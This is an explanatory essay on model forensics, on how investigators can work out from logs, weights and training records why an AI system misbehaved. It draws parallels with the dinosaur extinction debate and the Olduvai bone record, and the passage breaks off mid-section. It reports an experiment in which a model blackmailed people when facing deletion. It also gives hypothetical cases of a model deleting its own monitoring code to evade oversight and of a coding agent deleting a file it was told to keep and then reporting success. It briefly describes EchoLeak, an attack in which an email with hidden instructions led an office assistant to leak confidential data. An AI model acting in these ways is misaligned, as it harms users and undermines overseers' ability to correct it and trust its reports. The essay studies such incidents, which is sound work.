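# Reconstructing why an AI system misbehaved from incomplete traces after the fact

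## What has to be explained, and what evidence is left

Model forensics is the work of finding out why an AI system did something harmful or unwanted. Investigators rarely have all the evidence they want. They may have some logs, samples of what the system wrote on other occasions, part of the training record, the recollections of the people who built or used it, and perhaps the model itself. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, compares the work to a police laboratory's analysis of DNA or ballistics.

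Geologists, palaeontologists and archaeologists have faced the same problem for much longer. They reason from traces. A trace is anything that survives from a past event and carries information about it, such as a rock layer, a cut mark on a bone or a log entry. They have also argued at length about how far traces can establish a cause, and many of those arguments also apply to software.

The right fix can depend on why the model misbehaved. Suppose a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model was evading oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs something stronger and more expensive.

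### Four questions about one deleted file

In a smaller, invented case, a developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code with little supervision, to make a failing test pass. The request ends with "keep settings.old". The project has two files with that name, one in the app folder and a spare copy in the backup folder, and the one in app is making the test fail. The agent deletes the file in app, which is the one the developer wanted to keep. The test then passes, and the agent reports success.

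"Why did it do that?" bundles together four questions.

- What happened? Which command removed which file, when, and under whose permissions?
- What in the situation triggered it? Here the candidates are the failing test and the two files with one name.
- What tendency in the model made it respond to the trigger in this way? Perhaps it handles ambiguous names badly. Perhaps it removes whatever stands between it and a passing test.
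- What in training or in the organisation produced that tendency and let it act? Someone chose what the training would reward, and someone let the agent delete files without asking.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide causes similarly. System factors come from development and design, and contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent took in its inputs, interpreted them, chose or acted. Ezell et al. place cognitive errors closest to the harm and treat them as products of the other factors. They add that the term "cognitive error" does not imply a human-like mental state. Neither do "misread" and "ignored" below, which are shorthand for two ways of processing an instruction that predict different behaviour.

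A trigger is the condition that set off the act on this occasion. A root cause is an earlier condition that, if changed, would have prevented the incident and others like it. If the developer had given the spare copy another name, this deletion might never have happened, but the agent could have removed some other file the week after. A rule that the agent must ask before deleting anything would have prevented both deletions. A different reward in training might have done the same, so the missing rule and the reward can both count as root causes.

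*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which a trigger explains only part of the misbehavior. In their scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion, and the prompt told it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to go on pursuing its goals. It blackmailed people in 86% of runs. Without that line in the prompt, the rate fell to 18%, so the line was a large part of the trigger. But 18% is still high, and the experiment doesn't show what in training made the model so responsive to the line.

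What investigators look for also depends on whether they are explaining a single deletion or a pattern of deletions. To explain a pattern, say deletions in one run out of ten across many projects, they look for what the runs share, such as the training, the standing instructions or a default permission. To explain a single deletion, they look for what was peculiar to that run. Chance may be part of the explanation, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

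### How a model comes to act, and why it may act differently next time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token that could come next. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training, determine those scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as several stages of repeatedly adjusting the weights using examples. The first and longest stage teaches the model patterns from large amounts of data, and later stages refine its behaviour.

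One of the later methods is reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the developer presents a prompt, the model writes responses, the developer rates them, and an update to the weights makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The rating comes from a reward signal, such as a test result or a user's thumbs-up. If a coding agent is rewarded only for passing a test, a run that deletes the awkward file gets the same reward as a run that repairs the fault.

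In ordinary use, the model's weights stay fixed and its input text varies. The text usually starts with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the user may never see. The user's request comes next, followed, for an agent, by the result of each command it issues. Ordinary code around the model, known as scaffolding, assembles this text and carries out the commands. Many models also write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before they answer or act. A transcript is the stored record of one run, with its inputs, reasoning, actions and results.

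Two runs from an identical start can still part ways. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support agent with four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The model gives them scores *z* of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A standard formula turns scores into probabilities,

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

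where *T*, the temperature, controls how evenly the probability spreads. At *T* = 1 the result is about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The software then draws one token at random with those odds, so more than a third of runs do something other than look up the order. Whatever it draws becomes part of the text, and every later step builds on it. Lowering *T* to 0.5 raises the first option to 87%.

A model's output can still vary at temperature zero, even though the software always takes the top-scoring token. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gave one model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 runs placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

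Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change a total: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines proposed that the texts differed because servers handle requests in batches, whose size affects the order of addition and depends on how many other people are using the server. When they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out identical. They also tested a common explanation, that the processor's many cores finish, and therefore add, in an unpredictable order. They repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor and got the same result to the last bit, which counts against that explanation.

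These differences are tiny and change nothing for most tokens. But when the top two scores are close, they can change which token is chosen, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains. For runs above temperature zero, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one near 0 or 1. If an agent is almost equally likely to delete a file or ask about it, other people's traffic could therefore change which it does.

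### Which trace bears on which question

| Trace | What it can help to settle | In the case of the deleted file |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and transcripts | What happened; the trigger; with reasoning text, sometimes the tendency | The delete command, its time, and the folder listings the agent had received |
| Weights | The tendency | New runs of the same model on the same or altered requests |
| Outputs from other occasions | Whether there is a pattern | Deletions by the same agent in other projects |
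| Training records | Where the tendency came from | The reward rules, and saved earlier versions of the model |
| People's accounts | Decisions in the organisation; gaps in the logs | Who allowed deletion without approval, and what warnings they had |

Reasoning text seems the most useful of these records. Ezell and colleagues list it among the few that bear on all three of their kinds of cause, whereas user prompts help only with contextual factors and change logs only with system factors. But they warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. An investigator does best to treat it as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

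Training records can show when a model acquired a tendency. The makers of OLMo 2, a family of models, released intermediate versions along with the finished ones. This let Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, compare behaviour before and after a single training stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Goodfire found that a harmful behaviour emerged during that stage. Its researchers then ranked the training examples by how suspect they were as a cause, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and ran the stage again. Few outsiders can do this kind of analysis on a commercial model.

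People can report things that no log records, but their accounts can differ. After an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collected statements from two employees. A model designer pointed to a system message with unintended effects, while the head of model behaviour said the company had not built enough nuance into its use of user feedback. Both could be right, since a system message and a training choice can contribute to the same behaviour. OpenAI also disclosed an organisational cause that left no trace in the model's weights: some expert testers had found the model slightly off before launch, but the company went ahead because users in a trial liked it.

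Some of this evidence is kept only briefly or not at all. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing unless the law required it. Archaeologists would count these rules as formation processes, the events that create, alter or destroy traces before an investigator arrives.

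### Weighing a trace

Suppose the investigators of the deleted file have two rival hypotheses. H1 is that the agent misread the instruction and thought it referred to the copy in backup. H2 is that the agent understood which file the instruction meant but ignored it and deleted the file so that the test would pass. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes more generally between a mistake, where the system causes harm without realising it, and misalignment, where the system knows the act violates the user's intent and goes ahead.

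The likelihood ratio measures how far a trace favours one hypothesis over the other:

likelihood ratio = P(trace given H1) / P(trace given H2).

Suppose the agent's closing report openly lists app/settings.old among the files it removed. An agent that had misread the instruction would have had no reason to leave this out, so we might put the probability of an open listing at 0.8. An agent that had knowingly broken the instruction would more often have kept quiet, so we might put it at 0.2. The ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and multiplying the odds held before seeing the trace by this ratio gives the updated odds. Investigators who began at even odds now stand at 4 to 1 for misreading, a probability of 80%. Colleagues who agree about the trace but began at 1 to 4 for misreading reach only even odds.

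The file is gone under either hypothesis, so the log entry for the deletion has probability 1 under both H1 and H2. The ratio is 1, and even odds stay even. This is easy to forget in practice because the deletion is the most alarming item in the record. The passing test and more screenshots of the missing file don't change the odds either. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, is based on the point that a concerning act does not by itself establish misalignment, because confusion can produce the same act.

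EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public record whether the model had failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's or had distinguished them and complied anyway. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination. Resolving it would require what Carol Cleland calls a smoking gun, a trace that makes one explanation clearly better than its rivals. Ezell and colleagues thought investigators should look for one in the detailed logs, the reasoning text and the change records, none of which were public.

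Several weak traces can together be strong evidence, but their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the traces are independent of one another given each hypothesis. If the agent's reasoning text mentions keeping the backup copy and its closing report repeats the remark, the two count roughly as one piece of evidence, because the model had the reasoning in its context when it wrote the report.

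### Running the model again

Investigators can rerun a stored AI model as often as they like, whereas scientists who study the deep past can't repeat an asteroid impact with a smaller asteroid. In resampling, investigators restart the model many times from a chosen point in the transcript and count how often it does the same thing. In an edited rerun, they first change one detail, for example by replacing "keep settings.old" with "keep app/settings.old". Deletions should nearly stop if the agent had misread the original instruction, but continue about as often if it had ignored it. The rerun therefore produces a trace that is much more likely under one hypothesis than the other, which the original log didn't provide.

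*If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites a study by Singh in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro was explicitly told to use only one specified tool. When that tool was corrupted, the model broke the order, which looked like deliberate deception. The behaviour disappeared once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

An edit can mislead if it's meant to change one factor but also changes another. Writing out the full path removes the ambiguity, but it may also make the instruction more prominent, which might be enough for a model that tends to overlook less noticeable instructions to follow it. Another edit that adds emphasis but keeps the ambiguity would help separate the two effects.

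Rerunning the agent may not reproduce the original event. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a model's output is fully reproducible if the weights, text, settings, random-number generator state and numerical environment are all the same. An outside investigator seldom controls all of these, and no setting can restore a web page or database that has since changed. A rerun requires at least a saved transcript and a snapshot of the files from the time of the event. Even with both, a few reruns without the misbehavior prove little. If the agent deletes a file in one run out of ten, the chance that ten reruns in a row leave it alone is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A rerun that does delete the file shows that the model can act this way under these conditions, but the original deletion may have come about differently.

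## The end-Cretaceous extinction: choosing among causes that cannot be rerun

About 66 million years ago, at the end of the Cretaceous period, roughly three quarters of species died out, including all the dinosaurs except the birds. Nobody can rerun the Cretaceous with one suspected cause removed, so geologists and palaeontologists have to work from the evidence that survives in the rocks. Much of that evidence lies in or near a thin layer of clay between the Cretaceous rock and the younger Paleogene rock above.

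*Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun* (Cleland, 2013) lists six of the explanations for the extinction that palaeontologists were considering before 1980: climate change, extensive volcanism, a pandemic, a nearby supernova, a meteorite impact, and evolutionary senescence, the idea that a lineage can age and die much as an individual does. None had strong evidence, and many palaeontologists suspected that nobody would ever know the cause.

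### The iridium layer

The physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel found the first strong evidence while trying to find out how long the boundary clay had taken to settle. They measured the clay's iridium because cosmic dust carries this metal to Earth at a slow and fairly steady rate, so clay that settled slowly should contain more of it.

The clay contained 10 parts per billion of iridium, against a background of about 0.3, according to Cleland (2002) in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*. The team's 1980 paper reported increases of roughly 30 times in Italy, 160 times in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand, and later field studies found the excess worldwide. The paper dated the extinction to 65 million years ago, which geologists later revised to 66 million, according to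 Astronomy's *June 6, 1980* (2025).

Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust because most of it sank towards the core with the iron while the planet was forming. Many asteroids contain much more, so an impact explained the layer well. But volcanologists soon pointed out that volcanoes bring up material from deep in the Earth. They had a candidate in the Deccan Traps, a vast region of lava flows in west-central India of about the same age as the extinction.

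A nearby supernova could have scattered iridium over the Earth too, so the Alvarez team needed another trace to test that idea. The explosion should also have delivered plutonium-244. Half of this isotope decays in about 80 million years, so more than half of what arrived with the iridium would still be there. An asteroid would have brought practically none, because its original plutonium-244 had been decaying since the solar system formed 4.5 billion years ago. The team found no plutonium-244 in the clay, which counted heavily against a supernova.

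Palaeontologists stopped taking disease seriously as an explanation once they knew about the iridium layer, even though the iridium had no direct bearing on disease. A pandemic could have killed the dinosaurs shortly before or after an impact. Cleland explains that the iridium strongly supported two events, either of which could cause a mass extinction. Anyone who still favoured disease now had to suppose that a second, unrelated catastrophe had struck at about the same time.

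### Shocked quartz and the crater

Fractured quartz helped geologists distinguish an impact from volcanism. In 1984 Bruce Bohor and colleagues reported quartz grains from the boundary layer with intersecting sets of parallel fractures. Such fractures form only under enormous pressure, and geologists knew of them only from meteorite craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. Some suggested that a massive eruption might also produce them, but fieldwork did not support this. Other field studies weakened the claim that eruptions could spread iridium worldwide. According to Cleland, the iridium and the quartz together convinced most geologists that a huge meteorite had struck.

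Later, in 1991, Alan Hildebrand and colleagues identified a crater of the right age at Chicxulub, on Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. It lies under about a kilometre of younger rock, and surveys had detected it as a circular gravity anomaly at least 170 kilometres across.

Failing to find a crater would have weakened the impact hypothesis only slightly, because water covers 70% of the planet and plate movement has carried much of the old ocean floor into the mantle. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an impact had a 30% chance of leaving a crater that geologists could find, and that without an impact the chance of finding one of the right size and age was 0.1%. Finding the crater would then multiply the odds of an impact by 300, while failing to find it would multiply them by about 0.7.

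Cleland argues similarly, though without numbers, that predictions about the distant past are usually too vague for failure to count against a hypothesis, although a success can carry great weight. She holds that historical scientists accept a hypothesis because it explains the traces, and that prediction matters mainly as a guide to where to look. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, objects that this defines prediction too narrowly, as something that must follow logically from the hypothesis. Given the numbers above, the crater was a real prediction, as Turner's broader definition allows, but failing to find it would have been only weak evidence against the hypothesis, which fits Cleland's view.

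### From impact to extinction

Palaeontologists were harder to convince than geologists, because a meteorite can strike without causing a mass extinction. If this one was responsible, the extinctions had to be worldwide and, by geological standards, instantaneous. The fossil record was too coarse to distinguish deaths within a few years from deaths spread over 10,000 or even 500,000 years. Some fossils also suggested that the extinctions were well under way before the impact, in which case the meteorite had at most completed an extinction that something else had begun.

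Peter Ward looked for the cause of the extinction by studying ammonites, extinct relatives of the squid with coiled shells. On the Spanish side of the Bay of Biscay, the highest ammonite he could find lay 10 metres below the boundary, and he suspected that the group had died out tens of thousands of years too early for the meteorite to have killed it. A short distance up the coast in France, he then found plenty of ammonites within a metre of the boundary, so the gap in Spain apparently reflected a local crisis. The French fossils were much better evidence than the Spanish gap, which could have had many causes, because fresh remains that close to the boundary meant that ammonites were still alive then.

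Other fossils were also evidence against a slow decline. The shells of foraminifera, tiny single-celled sea creatures, changed markedly across the boundary. Kirk Johnson and Leo Hickey found abundant pollen from flowering plants right up to the boundary and abundant fern spores just above it. Botanists had seen ferns spread quickly over ground devastated by the eruption of Mount St. Helens. Most palaeontologists now accepted that the impact had caused the extinction.

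| Find | Impact | Volcanism | Supernova | Disease, climate change, senescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide iridium | Strong support | Support at first, then much less | Support at first | No direct effect, but two rivals now explained more |
| No plutonium-244 | As expected | As expected | Strong evidence against | No bearing |
| Shocked quartz | Strong support | Evidence against it as the source of the layer | No support | No bearing |
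| Chicxulub crater | Strong support | No bearing | No bearing | No bearing |
| Sudden change in many kinds of fossil | Support for the impact as the killer | Evidence against a slow volcanic decline | Compatible | Hard to square with slow change, or with one disease |

### The dispute over the Deccan eruptions

These finds don't rule out harm from the eruptions in India. In 2012 Thomas Tobin and colleagues reported fossils from Seymour Island, off the Antarctic Peninsula, suggesting a mass extinction of sea life about 200,000 years before the impact. They accepted that a meteorite had struck, but proposed that the eruptions killed life in the sea and the meteorite later killed life on land. They cautioned that the earlier die-off might have been local, and Ward's experience in Spain shows why that needed checking.

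Geologists then tried to settle the order of events by dating the lava more precisely, and two teams published results in 2019. Blair Schoene and colleagues placed one large pulse of eruptions tens of thousands of years before the impact. Courtney Sprain and colleagues found no such distinct pulses and put about three quarters of the lava after the boundary. The volume of lava may also be a poor measure of the harm, since the gases changed the climate and needn't have escaped at the same rate as the lava. In 2020 Pincelli Hull and colleagues used ancient temperature records and models of the carbon cycle to estimate when the gases escaped. They concluded that the main release had begun and ended well before the impact, and that only the impact coincided with the extinction.

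It is hard to tell whether the asteroid impact or the volcanic eruptions caused the extinction because they would have left some of the same traces. Both put sulphur and carbon dioxide into the air, and both could have cooled the climate, warmed it and damaged life in the sea. Researchers therefore have to rely heavily on timing, but the dates for the lava aren't nearly precise enough to match a catastrophe that may have lasted only years.

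In 2025 Andrew Flynn and colleagues dated a varied group of dinosaurs in New Mexico to roughly the last 400,000 years of the Cretaceous. This is evidence against a decline lasting millions of years, but it doesn't rule out a crisis in the last few tens of thousands. *Heat-trapping asteroid dust may have incinerated the dinosaurs within hours* (Riddle 2026) describes how debris from the impact began to heat the atmosphere within minutes and fine dust trapped the heat. If this is right, the impact was enough to kill the dinosaurs without volcanic eruptions. It would not settle whether the eruptions had already weakened life in the sea.

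### Cleland's smoking gun

Cleland treats the case as typical of how scientists study single events in the distant past. They start with a puzzling set of traces and propose several causes that could explain it. Then they search for a smoking gun to choose between them. In her 2002 paper, Cleland described a smoking gun as a trace that unambiguously identifies one of the available hypotheses as the best explanation. By 2013 she allowed that a smoking gun could favour more than one hypothesis, and stressed that a trace can be a smoking gun only in combination with the rest of the evidence.

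The later definition of a smoking gun fits the extinction better than the 2002 definition. The iridium was compatible with both impact and volcanism, so it would fail the 2002 definition. The quartz decided between those two, but only because the iridium had already led researchers to focus on them. But Cleland also counts the ammonites, foraminifera, pollen and spores together as a smoking gun, because she allows one to consist of a large and varied body of new evidence. Defined this broadly, the term covers almost any evidence that strengthens one hypothesis, and her account comes close to the advice to keep looking for evidence.

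Turner's example of the Lilliput effect, the tendency for animals to be smaller after a mass extinction than before it, fits Cleland's account badly. The effect shows up only across vast numbers of fossils, so no single fossil could establish it or reveal its cause. Turner also points out that Cleland's account leaves out modelling. That omission matters in the Deccan dispute, because Hull and colleagues needed a model of the carbon cycle to infer anything about volcanic gas from their temperature records.

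Cleland also argues that the search for a smoking gun is reasonable, drawing on what the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. Lewis claimed that most events leave many separate sets of traces, and that any one set, together with the laws of nature, is enough to establish that the event occurred. Cleland's example is a baseball that breaks a bedroom window, leaving a ball on the floor and glass on both sides of the frame. A few suitably scattered pieces of glass are enough to work out what happened, and a different few would do just as well.

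Predicting effects from causes is less certain. A short circuit can set a house on fire only if there is something to burn and no sprinkler puts it out, so someone who knew only about the short circuit couldn't be sure of the fire. Cleland (2012), in *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences*, makes the same contrast with volcanoes. Geologists can confidently infer an eruption at Yellowstone 2.1 million years ago from a small part of its debris, but they find it much harder to predict the next eruption of Vesuvius.

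The asymmetry is also why it's so hard to commit a perfect crime. Not committing the crime would prevent all its traces at once, but afterward the criminal has to remove each footprint, fingerprint, flake of skin and patch of disturbed dust separately.

Cleland (2001), in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, concedes that the traces might only make an event highly probable, whereas Lewis held that they guarantee it. She thinks high probability is enough for her purpose, because if most events leave many sets of traces that would each make them highly probable, scientists have good reason to keep looking for such a set.

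### Turner's objection

Lewis's claim could be true and still be of little use to scientists, because it requires only that traces exist, not that anyone can read them. Turner (2005), in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science*, argues that an event can leave more than enough traces to determine what happened while the evidence people have fits two hypotheses equally well. Cleland herself had conceded that some traces may be too small, too scattered or too complicated for any human to decode.

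Natural processes widen the gap by destroying information. Erosion removes rock, and subduction carries the sea floor into the mantle. Other processes produce the same result from different starting points. A marble released anywhere on the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so its final position doesn't show where it started. The marble also warmed the bowl very slightly and stirred the air as it rolled, so Lewis could still say that traces of its path exist, but nobody is going to recover the path from them.

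Turner calls the resulting problem local underdetermination. It is local because it concerns particular rival hypotheses, such as two about a dinosaur's colour. Philosophers also discuss a general version, on which any evidence fits more than one theory. Turner holds that local problems are more common in historical science than in experimental science, and that this puts historical science at a disadvantage. An experimenter whose results fit two hypotheses can often set up a new experiment for which they predict different results, but a palaeontologist can only search for existing traces, and the ones that would distinguish the hypotheses may not have survived.

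Cleland replies that Turner fails to distinguish information that scientists can't get at today from information that is lost for good. The iridium had been in the clay all along, but nobody could have detected it before nuclear physics supplied the instruments. The Chicxulub crater could not be detected from the surface until people could measure small differences in gravity. Turner had cited dinosaur colour as something palaeontologists would never discover, but it turned out to be partly recoverable. In 2010 two teams used preserved granules of the pigment melanin to reconstruct the colour patterns of a couple of small feathered dinosaurs from China. Cleland accepts that traces degrade, that a few events may leave none, and that without new methods scientists may have to live with several equally good hypotheses. She considers it an open question how much information is lost for ever.

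The melanin shows that Turner's example was wrong and that people are bad at telling in advance which information is gone. That is a good reason not to give up, but Turner's argument still holds, because the traces needed for any particular question may not have survived, and most dinosaurs left no feathers to examine.

The extinction supports both of them, on different questions. Cleland's argument suits the question of whether a meteorite struck. The impact left iridium, quartz and a crater, and geologists were convinced before they had the crater. How much the Deccan eruptions contributed is more like Turner's problem. To settle it, scientists need to know what would have happened to the same species if the meteorite had struck a world without the eruptions. No such world existed to leave traces, so they have to combine the traces of this one with a model of how climate and living things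 respond.

### Evidence that agrees, and histories that fit together

In 2011 Patrick Forber and Eric Griffith argued instead that the main support comes from independent lines of evidence that lead to the same conclusion. Currie sets out their reasoning in *Hot-Blooded Gluttons*. Any test of a hypothesis relies on further assumptions, such as those about the instruments or how the trace formed. When a test gives an unwelcome result, a defender can blame one of these assumptions and keep the hypothesis. But if two tests rely on different assumptions, one mistake can't explain away both results, and two unrelated mistakes are unlikely to lead to the same wrong answer.

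The case for an impact fits this description well. Geologists interpret the iridium by assuming they know how the metal is distributed through the Earth and the solar system, and the quartz by assuming they know what pressures fracture it. Someone who discovered a new way for volcanoes to spread iridium would still have to explain the quartz.

Ammonites, plankton and plants are very different organisms, but their fossils aren't fully independent evidence of a sudden extinction, because missing rock can distort the record of all three. If sediment stopped settling for 50,000 years, or later washed away, a slow decline would look abrupt in every group. Adding a fourth group from the same outcrop wouldn't help, but studying a complete outcrop somewhere else would.

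Currie argues that both accounts focus too much on the link between a past event and its present traces, because scientists also use links between one past event or condition and another. His main example is the sauropods, the huge long-necked dinosaurs. The fine structure of their bones shows that they could grow from about 5 kilograms to 50 tons in around 20 years, too fast for a cold-blooded animal. But a warm-blooded animal needs a great deal of food. An elephant weighing 5 tons, a tenth as much, browses for 16 hours a day.

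P. Martin Sander and Marcus Clauss suggested that sauropods could have eaten enough by swallowing plants without chewing and using their long necks to reach a lot of food while moving very little. Evidence that sauropods were warm-blooded makes this way of feeding more likely, since they would have needed something like it to get enough food. Support also runs the other way, because evidence that they fed like this weakens the objection that a warm-blooded sauropod couldn't have eaten enough. Currie calls two explanations mutually supporting if each is more likely when the other is true.

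Parts of the extinction story also support each other. A sudden worldwide die-off is more likely if the meteorite could kill within hours or months, and a fast way of killing is more credible if the die-off was sudden. Whether the dinosaurs were already declining, which is disputed, also affects how much of their loss the meteorite has to explain. Two guesses can seem to support each other when neither has independent evidence. Currie's account of sauropods avoids this because bones provide evidence for warm blood, while studies of necks, teeth and plants provide separate evidence for feeding. The hot dust proposal needs independent evidence too. If its only support were that it would explain a fast extinction, it couldn't also be evidence that the extinction was fast.

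Currie doesn't want coherence to replace smoking guns or independent evidence. He thinks historical scientists are opportunists who use whatever method gets them further. Research on the extinction supports his view. The quartz was a smoking gun for the impact, agreement between independent traces made that result secure, and judgments about the eruptions' role now depend largely on how well a whole sequence of past events fits together.

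### Traces in logs and weights

Software sometimes leaves many traces of a single event, as Cleland's argument requires. When the coding agent deleted app/settings.old, its command may have left an entry in the transcript and another in the operating system's records. The last backup may still contain the file. If the agent also sent an email or called another company's service, records will exist on machines that neither the developer nor the maker of the model controls. An investigator who has lost the transcript could still recover a good deal from the other traces.

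Computer records are much easier to erase than the traces of a burglary. A burglar has to remove each footprint separately, but one command or expiry rule can delete a million records together. A rule that deletes logs after 30 days removes both the record of the incident and the records of ordinary runs that investigators would have compared it with. Extra copies protect against this kind of loss, but they aren't independent evidence, because if the program that wrote the log recorded the wrong folder, every copy will contain the same error.

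Some information is lost while the model is running. Ordinary logs keep each token the software picked but not the scores behind the choice, so nobody can tell from the text alone whether the agent had a 95% or a 5% chance of issuing the delete command. Long-running agents may also replace earlier parts of their input with a summary to save space. If the summary drops the words "keep settings.old" and nobody saved the original, an agent that no longer had the instruction when it acted may look like one that ignored it.

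Weights are a different kind of trace. Training can turn one badly chosen reward into a tendency that appears in thousands of conversations, and each conversation is some evidence of that tendency. Anyone with the weights can also produce new outputs and, if the exact input survives, recompute the lost scores at least approximately. This removes much of the disadvantage that Turner sees in historical science, but only for questions about the model's tendencies. Finding out what happened in a particular run still requires the records of that run.

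Training also erases its own history, because the finished model contains only the sum of all the adjustments to its weights. Two different histories can produce models that behave alike. Saved intermediate versions and the training data preserve some of the lost history. Further training can destroy more evidence. If a company trains a bad habit out of its model and keeps no copy of the old version, it loses the best means of finding out what the habit was.

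Nobody planned which rocks would survive, but a company decides what its AI systems record. Currie (2020), in *Stepping Forwards by Looking Back*, argues that even in the historical sciences, the debate about lost information has paid too little attention to how people generate, select and look after their data. For AI systems, people make many of these decisions before the incident, and no later tool can recover a log entry that was never written. Saved weights are more like the boundary clay, which held its iridium for 66 million years before anyone could measure it. Better interpretability tools, which read information from a model's internal activity, may one day find information in an old model that nobody can find now, provided someone has kept the model.

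## The animal bones at Olduvai Gorge: how a record forms and what experiments can show about it

Archaeologists can repeat small parts of the past they study, unlike the geologists who study the extinction. They can leave one carcass to lions, butcher another with stone tools, and compare the damage with the marks on ancient bones. For some forty years they have used such experiments to argue about the animal bones at FLK Zinj, a site about 1.84 million years old at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. They disagree about whether early humans hunted the animals or scavenged what carnivores had left.

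Cobo-Sánchez, Pizarro-Monzo and colleagues (2022), in *Computer vision supports primary access to meat by early Homo*, explain why it matters whether early humans hunted or scavenged. Hunting large animals could have led them to cooperate closely and share food. Passive scavenging (waiting until the carnivores have finished eating) would not necessarily have encouraged either.

### From living floor to leftovers

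Mary Leakey excavated the site and found stone tools, about 60,000 pieces of bone, and fossils of hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. She interpreted the site as a living floor, a surface where hominins had camped and eaten. Glynn Isaac used sites like it to build a wider theory that hominins carried food to a home base and shared it. Leakey's interpretation and Isaac's theory both relied on the tools and bones lying together.

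Lewis Binford objected in 1981 that tools and bones can end up together for other reasons. He argued that carnivores had killed and eaten most of the animals, and that hominins had come later for scraps of meat and marrow. In the same year Henry Bunn, and separately Rick Potts and Pat Shipman, reported cut marks on the bones. The marks showed that someone had used stone tools on the carcasses, but scavengers using tools would have left cut marks too. Potts and Shipman thought the hominins had been removing skin and tendons.

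In *Systematic Butchery by Plio/Pleistocene Hominids at Olduvai Gorge, Tanzania* (1986), Bunn and Kroll argued that the position of the marks revealed more. According to the counts quoted by Pickering and Domínguez-Rodrigo (2006) in *The Oldowan*, 62% of the cut-marked bones from smaller animals and 39.2% of those from larger ones came from the meaty upper and middle parts of the legs. On these meaty bones, more than 60% of the cut marks were on the shaft, away from the joints. Bunn and Kroll concluded that hominins had removed a lot of meat. Binford replied that the hominins could have been cutting dried meat off old carcasses, and Rob Blumenschine that they could have been cutting off scraps left by big cats.

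In 1995 Blumenschine proposed a sequence with three stages. In his account, big cats killed the animals and ate most of the meat, leaving tooth marks on the shafts of the bones. Hominins then carried the leg bones to the site and broke them with stones for the marrow, which left percussion marks. Hyenas came last and ate the greasy ends of the bones, leaving tooth marks near the ends.

Manuel Domínguez-Rodrigo has argued since 1997 that hominins reached the carcasses while the meat was still on them, and he wrote or co-wrote many of the later studies that support this view. Both sides accept that hominins cut and broke the bones and that hyenas gnawed them afterwards. They disagree about whether a big cat had eaten the meat before the hominins arrived.

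### Why the bones are a biased sample

The archaeologist Michael Schiffer divided formation processes into cultural ones, such as throwing out rubbish or reusing a tool, and natural ones, such as decay, flooding and burial. These processes may produce patterns in the finds that have little to do with the behaviour archaeologists want to explain, so archaeologists have to identify the processes first. For animal remains, this is the task of taphonomy, the study of how remains become fossils.

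Hyenas shape the bone record by preferentially destroying less dense bones, such as vertebrae, and the soft ends of leg bones. In Blumenschine's feeding experiments they ate small carcasses almost completely, so Parkinson, Plummer and colleagues (2021), in *Meat on the menu*, could use his hyena-damaged bones only as a comparison for larger animals. If a site has many leg bones and few vertebrae, hominins may have carried only the legs there, or hyenas may have eaten the vertebrae.

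Breakage also distorts the count. According to experiments by Salvatore Capaldo, a carcass that people have processed yields about 86 fragments of leg bone, and one that hyenas have ravaged yields about 14. An archaeologist who counts fragments therefore gives the first carcass about six times the weight of the second.

Domínguez-Rodrigo, Egeland and Pickering (2007), in a chapter of *Breathing Life into Fossils*, used these figures to show how a mixed deposit can mislead. Suppose people butcher one carcass and hyenas then gnaw the remains, marking about 17 of the 86 fragments. Hyenas also bring in another carcass and mark 11 of its 14 fragments. Tooth marks now appear on 28% of all the fragments. With seven hyena carcasses in the deposit, the figure passes 50%. Anyone who assumed that all the fragments had the same history might conclude that people reached the carcasses after the hyenas,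 although people were first at the only carcass they butchered.

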